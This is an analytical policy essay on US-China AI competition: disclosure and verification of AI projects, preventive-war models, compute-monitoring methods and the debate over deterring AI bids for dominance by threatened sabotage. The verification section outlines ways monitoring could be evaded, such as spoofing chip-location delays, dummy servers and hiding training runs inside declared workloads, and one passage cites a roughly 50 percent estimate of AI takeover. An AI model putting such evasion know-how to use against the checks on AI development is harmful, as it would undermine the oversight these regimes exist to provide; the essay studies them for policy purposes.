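A government that fears losing the race acts on a guess about how far its rival has got. Unlike a promise about nuclear launches, openness might improve that guess, if governments or companies showed each other enough about their AI projects for leaders to stop assuming the worst. But a country can hardly prove that its project is weak, even though proving that it is strong is easy.

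### What a project could reveal

| Information | What a rival learns | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power: how many chips, and where | The largest model the project could train | A list of targets |
| Training runs: their size and start dates | How soon a stronger model might appear | The laboratory's plans and pace |
| Test results | What finished models can do | Which dangerous abilities exist |
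| Safety practice: how the laboratory contains and corrects its models | How likely an accident is | Fairly little |
| Military uses | Whether AI is changing the balance of forces | Methods and weak points |

The choice of audience also involves tradeoffs. If a company publishes its test results, thousands of outsiders can check them, but terrorists can read them too. A confidential report to a rival government can include more detail, but only that government can judge it. If both sides trust them, inspectors could see the raw material and pass on only a conclusion.

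Each government wants the other to open up first. Around the start of September 2026, China's state broadcaster asked in a post why Washington wanted China to disclose risks before the United States had investigated its own companies, published the rules they use to identify dangers, and submitted them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post and says the United States has already met most of these demands. That is generous, since Illinois will not require independent audits of the most advanced models until January 2028, and the federal government still keeps secret the "voluntary framework" under which it screens American models before release.

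The think tank proposes that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It argues that American laboratories would gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese firms could build the safeguards into models that people worldwide download. It also wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. This kind of openness would take little effort and help both sides recognise an accident, but it would reveal little about which country is ahead.

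All of this is voluntary disclosure, in which the owner of the information chooses what to show. Verification means checking that the other side has kept to agreed rules, using methods that should work even if it is trying to hide something. A company that releases a model proves that it can build at least that model, but nothing it releases can prove that it has no better one in-house. American firms often have better models that they have not released. Rivals in an AI race would be reassured by evidence that the other side is not about to win, and only verification can provide it.

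### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps opens the debate in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and she bases her argument on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours often can't tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Each state then fears that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. Kreps thinks this explains the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other.

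She thinks AI adds to the problem because private companies make decisions that their governments may not control. Since she blames miscalculation more on ambiguity than on capability, she wants countries to pass through the ambiguous period quickly and visibly. She considers a "moderate" level of transparency enough, with governments able to see published test results, the scale of computing, and what companies disclose about their models. She doesn't ask for public code or inspections.

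Kreps's timeline of 15 to 30 years puts full AGI some time between 2040 and 2055. If each year of uncertainty carried a 2 percent chance of war, the total chance over 20 years would be 33 percent. A faster race that halved the period would lower the total to 18 percent. But if haste raised the annual chance to 5 percent, the total over those ten years would be 40 percent, higher than in the slower race. In this example, a faster race lowers the total chance of war only if it less than doubles the annual chance.

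Brundage believes that the AI race multiplies the danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after decades of work on strategic ideas, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might believe it was about to pass a point of no return. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did, which he takes as an admission that competition makes companies less cautious.

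Brundage also wants countries to see each other's projects, through common safety standards, audits, and rewards for taking part, but the two papers differ on whether this is possible in a fast race. So far the evidence favours Brundage, because the fast race of 2025 and 2026 has produced unreleased flagship models and a secret American testing framework. His timeline also weakens the case for acceleration, because if computers can do nearly all computer work by the end of 2027, there are hardly any murky years left to skip.

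Kreps hopes that AGI would steady crises by forecasting how each side will react, with governments and companies running separate simulations that share common formats. That might help once AGI exists, but it can't help in the window before then, and a government in a crisis may distrust a forecast from its rival's AI. Kreps also admits that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up alone may fall behind, and she suggests small, checkable steps, which would be useful whether or not anyone speeds up AI development.

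### When openness prevents a war and when it starts one

The preventive-war model set out earlier assumed that the declining state knew how much stronger its rival would become. Now suppose the state is unsure, and believes there is a probability m that the rival's project will succeed. If it succeeds, the rival's chance of winning a later war rises to 0.9. If it fails, that chance stays at 0.5. War still costs 0.2 and the weight of the future is still 0.9.

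Attacking now is worth 0.30, as before. If the project succeeds, waiting is worth 0.10, because the declining state gets nothing after the shift. If nothing changes, waiting is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37. The expected value of waiting is therefore

0.10m + 0.37(1 − m) = 0.37 − 0.27m

This drops below 0.30 when m is above 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26.

| Belief that the rival will succeed (m) | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Result |
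|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.343 | 0.30 | Waits |
| 0.4 | 0.262 | 0.30 | Attacks |
| 0.9 | 0.127 | 0.30 | Attacks |

Disclosure prevents a war if it lowers m from 0.4 to 0.1, but causes one if it raises m from 0.1 to 0.9, even when the disclosure is accurate.

Honest evidence may not be reassuring. Suppose a government would attack if it put a rival project's chance of success at 40 percent. If that estimate is sound, full disclosure has a 40 percent chance of confirming its fear, but without disclosure it would certainly attack. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent would stay at peace without disclosure, and full disclosure gives it a 20 percent chance of learning something that makes it attack. Openness is therefore safest when rivals are already alarmed enough to attack, and most dangerous when they are complacent. Chinese leaders who expect a long and gradual competition, as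 many Chinese experts reportedly do, may be complacent.

Vague evidence can lead to fewer wars than clear evidence. Suppose 40 projects in 100 are strong, and an inspection clears every weak project but also wrongly clears half of the strong ones. It clears 80 projects, 20 of them strong, so a government puts a cleared project's chance of success at 0.25 and waits. War follows in 20 cases, compared with 40 under clear evidence. However, the declining state does better with clear evidence, so it would have a reason to reject a deliberately vague inspection.

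In the model, a country about to succeed wants to hide its progress because disclosure invites an attack, while a country whose project is failing wants its rival to know. If weak projects could easily prove that they were weak, rivals could infer from a country's silence that it was close to success. Because weak projects can't easily do this, a silent government may be winning or losing, or may keep secrets regardless of its progress.

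Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that transparency tends to make a rival better able to attack as well as less suspicious. Suppose a report on data centres lowers m to 0.1 but also reveals their weakest points, and that this information will be out of date in a few months. If the information raises the value of attacking now from 0.30 to 0.35, the threshold for m falls from 0.26 to 0.07. m is now above the threshold, so the government attacks even though the report has persuaded it that the rival will probably fail.

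### Why governments refuse inspectors

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year still allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to show that both proposed numbers of inspections were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, rather than the output of a scientific instrument.

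Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this trade-off is the main reason that countries seldom limit their arms. A deal needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but the same access may reveal something that helps the other side to win a war. They find it in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone that his weapons programmes were over, which helped bring about the war of 2003.
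- **The great powers between the world wars.** Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful deal covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

Their model puts a number on how good the monitoring must be. Imagine a country that has promised not to train a very large AI model in secret. In any short period, cheating succeeds with chance λ, and otherwise the other side notices it with chance τ. Cheating costs k. If it succeeds, the cheater gains G compared with having no deal. S is what the deal saves the two countries together, which the other country can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The promise holds if

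δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that the cheater expects to lose, either because the other side catches it or because its success becomes obvious. The right side is its expected gain. If δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 5, k is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the other side must catch cheating at least 43 percent of the time to deter it. If λ doubles to 0.2, because a secret run now takes half as long, the required rate rises to 99 percent. Doubling the prize, G, instead has the same effect. Late in an AI race both λ and G should be rising, so monitoring that was adequate two years earlier may no longer be.

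Better monitoring usually means more access, but more access can also undermine the deal. If inspectors learn enough to make an attack attractive, the country that sent them may break the deal by attacking.

### The dead zone and the AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that the difficulty of inspecting a technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely a country uses it.

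| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: simple to monitor | Warships and aircraft: limited access is enough |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: inspectors need close access but learn little else | Drones, cyberweapons, AI: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because AI inspectors could learn more about a country's army and economy than nuclear inspectors do. To find out what a model is for, AI inspectors may need its code, its training data and details of its use. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn almost nothing about the country's conventional weapons, such as tanks.

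Daley is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring computers than software. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial plant that uses a lot of power, so, like a missile silo, it is harder to hide than a biology laboratory. But the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a spy agency and a weapons programme, and a rival could learn from records of its use how quickly the country could mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. The rival could also store those records and study them later with better AI. Monitoring computers is still the easier half of the problem, because the size and progress of a project matter more than its purpose for preventing an attack.

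Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies to shrink the dead zone. Members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by marking it with a hidden digital signature, running it on separate hardware, and requiring it to explain its decisions in a way people can follow. Members would audit each other, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI. Policy choices have created such differences before, though only as a side effect. Missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the 1960s, until both superpowers put their missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack and left the space rockets above ground.

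Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they stood to lose $600 million a year if the treaty shut them out of foreign markets. Governments are also large customers for AI and can set conditions on sales to their armed forces.

A country could cheat by leaving the signature off its military systems. An army that runs an ordinary civilian model has no marked system for auditors to find, and armies will often want civilian models because they are the best. The cartel also would not address the race to AGI. Beijing would learn which American systems were weapons, but not whether an American company was three months from AGI. Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel could work only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. A government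 considering a preventive attack believes that these conditions do not hold.

### What verification could prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that declared models came from the declared training, that test results are genuine, that known data centres are not doing unexplained work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A method that works well for one check may be useless for the others.

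A server can check roughly where an AI chip is by timing its replies. Modern AI chips carry a secret key that identifies them. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own.

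Smugglers could add delay to hide a chip's position, use a fast private line to make it seem closer, or take over one of the servers. The method also fails while chips are switched off. More importantly, it shows only where a chip is, not what it computes. It would help the US find American chips in China, but it would give China no information about American projects and the US none about Chinese-made chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, so China is unlikely to regard chips that report to American servers as a neutral measure.

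**Workload attestation** relies on chips that can run a program in a sealed area and sign a fingerprint of the code. An inspector compares this fingerprint with the declared one without seeing any secrets. In principle, this gives more detailed evidence than any other method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it still "requires R&D" before governments could rely on it for AI chips. China would also have to trust hardware that an American company designed, and Baker and colleagues note that countries may need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

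**Network taps.** Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, and an outside device could record that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would do this. Unlike attestation, it would not require both countries to trust the same chip. The gateway is only a design so far, and it would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, so someone would still have to work out whether the rules allowed it.

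**Energy use.** A chip has a maximum speed and draws power as it calculates, so inspectors could estimate a data centre's total work from power meters, subtract the declared work, and investigate the rest, which Brundage calls "dark compute". But if the estimate for a data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips is off by 10 percent, its owner could use 10,000 of them unnoticed. Over 90 days, at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

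Meters might also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, since training and answering users' questions draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, including bursts of training hidden inside work declared as serving users. This is laboratory research on a single type of chip, and nobody has shown that the method works across a data centre whose owner is trying to fool the sensors.

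On-site inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and check that the machines run. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as established and highly effective but invasive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. To guard against this, inspectors need to test whether machines work as well as read their labels.

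There are precedents for intrusive monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the more than 1,400 surveillance cameras that monitor nuclear material around the world, and the START I treaty, under which the superpowers shared nearly all the flight data from their missile tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. That is true, but physical access is what governments least want to give.

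**Evaluators and staff.** Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can run their own tests on unreleased models, so outside scrutiny would not have to wait the several months between training and release. But they can only test the models they know about, and Beijing might not trust an American evaluator's findings. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could uncover hidden work. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods most ready for use, and say their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. They would also work better in some countries than in others, since a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would run a much greater risk than an American one.

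| Method | What it can prove | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | A switched-on chip is near a known place | Says nothing about use | Prototype; about a year to install |
| Workload attestation | A chip ran the declared code | Both sides must trust the chip | Needs research, perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | What data moved through a cluster | Someone must interpret it | Design stage |
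| Energy use | Roughly how much work a site did | Errors can hide a large project | Laboratory stage |
| On-site inspection | Declared chips are there and work | Misses hidden sites | Usable now, if governments agree |
| Evaluators and staff | What known models can do; sometimes, that others exist | Depends on access and loyalty | Usable now, if governments agree |

### Could it be ready before the pressure peaks?

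If Brundage's forecast holds, most of the technical methods will come too late. Governments could have chip location checks, some inspections and confidential briefings in place by the end of 2027, but no way to prove what a rival's data centres are doing. Vaynman and Volpe expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s, which would leave time for attestation and network taps if both countries began testing them now. Kreps's timeline would leave plenty of time.

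Scientists from many countries worked for two decades on the monitoring system that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. That is a discouraging precedent, but Daley takes from it the more useful lesson that experts can test methods together before their governments agree on anything. He wants laboratories, chip makers and security specialists in both countries to run short trials, separately if necessary, that measure what each method detects and what it leaks. He also stresses speed, because a system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

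Both countries have a reason to agree to monitoring while neither is sure of winning. Daley suggests starting with advance notice of large training runs, which would let both keep racing but make surprises less likely. A country that expects a lasting monopoly has much less reason to sign, because giving notice would reduce its lead. Political change may also create an opportunity for agreement. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's argument that uncertainty after a change of leader, or during unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies.

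An early agreement would also be hard to leave quietly. Vaynman and Volpe note that Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But if a government reported its training runs for three years and then stopped, its rival would probably conclude that the government was about to win. In the preventive-war model, that conclusion could raise m from 0.1 to well above 0.26 in a day, and there would be no further reports to bring it down.

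## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Monitoring can show a government that its rival is about to win but cannot stop the rival, so some strategists would add a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage its project before it succeeds. If every government expected that, none would have much reason to try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

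### How the threat should work

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat already exists, because a large AI project is much easier to wreck than to build. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja gave some reasons in a reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers in September 2025. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

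*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "a bid for dominance" to mean above all an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. People using AI to help with their research would not provoke sabotage.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A rival that suffered the first steps could give up before anyone took the later ones.

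The authors know that such a regime could go wrong, so they add measures to steady it:

- Governments explain their ladders to each other in advance, so that a rival recognises a cyberattack on a training run as a warning about AI and does not mistake it for the start of a general war.
- They build the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
- They discuss which AI work would provoke sabotage, and keep revising the answer.
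- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals lose the ability to stop them.
- They accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They want it to hold for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify.

### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before the feared event, on evidence that may be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja call such action pre-emptive and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though it is preventive by Mueller's definition.

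In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. For instance, a missile launch is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, knows where it came from, and would almost certainly have enough surviving weapons to hit back. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

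Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these comparisons miss the point, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They add that the victim need not know who sabotaged it, since a government will hesitate to spend billions on a project that keeps failing, whoever is responsible. That is reasonable, but it conflicts with their own escalation ladder, where sabotage can serve as a warning. A warning works only if the victim knows who sent it and why. An anonymous saboteur still delays the project somewhat, but the victim may blame another country or its own engineers.

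Hiding an AI project is destabilizing, unlike hiding submarines, which makes a nuclear standoff more stable. Rivals cannot deter a project they cannot find, so they have a reason to attack it before it is hidden.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to launch AGI first, in which a worse potential catastrophe gives neither side more reason to wait, because a rival may go ahead anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the more destructive a war would be, the more a government must stand to gain before it strikes first. The model leaves out sabotage, which MAIM would add as a penalty for going ahead. That penalty would give a rival a reason to wait only if it believed the sabotage would happen and would work.

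### Three claims and two conclusions

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI to prevent this.
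3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The conclusions are that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, and that people should want this outcome because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the others about 60 percent if the claims before it hold. The probability that all of them hold is then roughly 25 percent. This figure is a poor measure of deterrence because he counts the second claim as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, China would have no need to attack, and the second claim would be false even though the threat had worked. The figure is also too generous in one respect, since a six-month delay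 might not stop the United States from reaching transformative AI alone.

Whether a country should prefer MAIM to racing depends on its values as well as its forecasts. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to his November 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Suppose an American official values a future led by the United States at 100, a future shared with China at 80, and either a takeover or a nuclear war at 0. At those odds, racing is worth 50. If a joint slowdown raised the chance of keeping control to 80 percent, it would be worth 64 (80 percent of 80), and the official should prefer MAIM as long as it carried less than about a 22 percent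 risk of nuclear war. If racing already offered an 80 percent chance of control and slowing down raised it only to 90 percent, racing would be better (80 against 72) even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

### Would the rival see it coming?

The first claim holds only if Chinese leaders notice and understand what is happening in time. Delaney thinks that if AI improved explosively within weeks, China might not react in time, and if it improved over many years, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. He expects something in between, which would leave China months or years to respond. But he notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence. Spying might not settle those doubts, because it is easier to learn what a laboratory is building than to predict what it will lead to.

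Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nations will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that existing measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

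Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but errors matter more once governments have promised to act on what they see. A threat deters only if holding back makes an attack less likely. Suppose Chinese intelligence would detect 80 percent of American bids for dominance and would mistake 30 percent of ordinary projects for bids. Holding back would then cut Washington's risk of sabotage from 80 percent to 30 percent. If the false alarm rate rose to 60 percent, holding back would cut the risk only to 60 percent, and Washington would have much less reason to do it.

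Proponents of this kind of deterrence hope that the threat of sabotage will itself persuade rivals to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. It could threaten to attack other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be close to blackmail, and Abecassis knows of no precedent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose beginning with espionage and adding inspections later, which would work only if espionage were good enough at the start to make the threat credible.

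### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has watched, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects usually continued at a slower pace, and he had not seen sabotage halt one. He admits that this is a small sample, and such results depend on how the exercises' designers expect sabotage to work.

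Delaney replies that computing power is currently highly concentrated, and that moving it underground or spreading it out would take years that China could use to catch up. Delaney also replies that a government that feared hidden tampering might refuse to trust its own AI with military work, and that China might achieve this just by claiming to have tampered with the AI.

Stealing a rival's model would be milder than any of this, because the victim keeps its project and so has less reason to retaliate. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says such theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

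Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A government that gives up its project loses the project, and a government whose project a rival destroys loses about the same. So why give up in advance? A small model shows how much this matters. Let G be the gain from winning and C the cost of running and protecting the project. Sabotage stops the project with chance k and does further harm L. If giving up is worth zero, which assumes that the rival gives up too, the threat deters when

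k > (G − C) / (G + L)

| Cost of the project (C) | Further harm (L) | Sabotage must work at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90% of the time |
| 10 | 50 | 60% of the time |
| 10 | 200 | 30% of the time |
| 40 | 0 | 60% of the time |

G is 100 in every row. If sabotage threatens only the project, it has to be almost certain to work. A larger L allows for less reliable sabotage, but the added harm has to come from the upper part of the ladder, where the saboteur also risks a war. Abecassis similarly argues that MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which works by making an action likely to fail. Because the denial is weak, MAIM tends to turn into deterrence by punishment, which is more dangerous.

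The last row supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps racing, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. A rival that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, and other governments could then justify stronger measures. Their argument is more convincing as a case that MAIM can slow a determined rival than that it can stop one.

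### Where is the line?

A government can advance towards a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI development suits this tactic because AI systems already do part of AI research, and their share can grow gradually. Abecassis adds that a company can move closer to a recursion without aiming for one, since a model that writes better software is probably also better at AI research. Companies often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training.

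Hendrycks and Khoja think that fully automated research is a clear enough line, and that vague lines also work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft flying near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO never would.

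These comparisons are only partly convincing. Attacking a power grid and flying into foreign airspace are unusual acts that a state can easily stay well away from, but improving AI is the normal business of some of the world's largest companies. To stay well away from a vague line, a government would have to restrain those companies long before it knew they were close to crossing it.

Governments would also have little time if the line is at fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis cites a view that it could happen too fast for rivals to respond. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research, and progress to become much faster, within the next year or two. If he is right, governments would have to agree on the line very soon.

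Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can monitor these more easily and would have time to react if the line were crossed. An early line seems the best answer to salami slicing, but it makes the threat harder to believe, because a government that would risk war to stop superintelligence might not risk war over a chip factory. Both countries would also have to give up many benefits of AI that threaten nobody.

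### Can sabotage stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney warn that threats of retaliation can also deter the saboteur. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such threats as proof that vague red lines deter, but the same threats would discourage China from attacking American data centres. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

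The third claim is that Washington would back down. Delaney thinks American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, so a negotiated slowdown would give the government most of what it wants. But giving in to sabotage may look weak, and China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through. Escalating gradually could show that China was serious. China would probably also have to leave the race, since Washington would likely escalate if China sabotaged American projects while building its own.

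The two governments would also disagree about which of them was the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. They may be right, but nuclear deterrence took hold after the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what the weapons did. Until something comparable happens with AI, most Americans would see sabotage as a foreign attack on an ordinary company's data centre.

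### Three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a country could stop rivals from attacking its AI projects and sorts the options into three strategies.

| Strategy | What the owner does | Main weakness | Effect on MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Hides, hardens or duplicates its facilities, or disables the attacker's weapons first | Expensive, and the owner pays in advance | Takes away the rival's power to sabotage |
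| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | Hard to believe after a small or anonymous attack | Makes sabotage riskier for the rival |
| Reassure and reward | Makes peace more attractive than attacking | Rivals may not believe it, and rewards can stop | Includes leaving its own facilities open to attack |

Under MAIM, both countries would rely mainly on reassurance, since each would leave the other able to stop it. Mueller doubts that the United States could deliberately make its AI vulnerable enough, even if it wanted to. American AI is large, spread over many sites and mostly privately owned, so this would be physically and politically hard. He also notes that vulnerability reassures rivals only if they think the punishment they could inflict would restrain the owner.

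Deterrence by sabotage and deterrence by retaliation imply opposite choices about where to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, to limit deaths and keep a conflict small. Mueller notes that a country relying on retaliation might instead place them near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to bring a fierce response. Remote sites therefore make sabotage less deadly but more tempting, because they lower the expected loss from striking first (f in the earlier pre-emption model).

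Some measures help whichever strategy a country follows. Mueller thinks the ability to identify an attacker is clearly worth having, and MAIM's escalation ladder also depends on it, because warnings must be attributable. His work has since moved towards protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to deter an attack. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

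### A lead that grows by small steps

Suppose the United States pulls ahead gradually, and no single model or data centre looks decisive. In the preventive-war model, suppose its chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05. China does better each time by waiting and deciding again later than by fighting now. It can expect 0.325 from waiting and 0.30 from fighting at the first step, 0.28 and 0.25 at the second, and 0.235 and 0.20 at the third. By the last step, fighting is worth nothing to China.

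China acts rationally in this example. It can see the whole path from the start, but one more delay always hurts it less than a war would. The result depends on the United States making generous concessions along the way. At the first step, the United States has to give up at least three-quarters of what the two countries are currently contending over. If it offers only half, waiting is worth 0.275 to China, and China attacks at once.

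MAIM might work better here than a threat of war, because China could answer small steps with small acts of sabotage. But Abecassis's exercises suggest that both sides would then sabotage each other constantly while both projects continued more slowly. The slowdown might be worth having, but neither government would have decided not to bid for dominance. Each would also get used to attacks on its infrastructure, and might overlook one that signalled something worse.

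Deterrence is hardest when a long series of small steps is followed by a sudden recursion, because a government that had tolerated every step would have no established line left to enforce.

### A 60 percent warning

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports a 60 percent chance that an American company has begun the training run that will decide the race. Deterrence may already have failed, and China must decide whether to carry out its threat of sabotage.

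Suppose China would lose 100 units if the US succeeded and 200 if there were a war. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping a real run, and a 10 percent chance of starting a war whether or not the run is real. China could also spend a month checking the report and sabotage the run only if the report is correct, but by then the run would be further along and harder to stop.

| Choice | China's expected loss |
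|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 |
| Sabotage now | 50 |
| Check first; sabotage then works 40% of the time | 48 |
| Check first; sabotage then works 30% of the time | 54 |

Checking first is best if sabotage would still have more than about a 37 percent chance of success after a month's delay; otherwise, sabotaging at once is best. So the faster the training run, the stronger the case for attacking on unconfirmed evidence. If the risk of war were 20 percent, sabotaging now would have an expected loss of 70, and China would do better to hold off.

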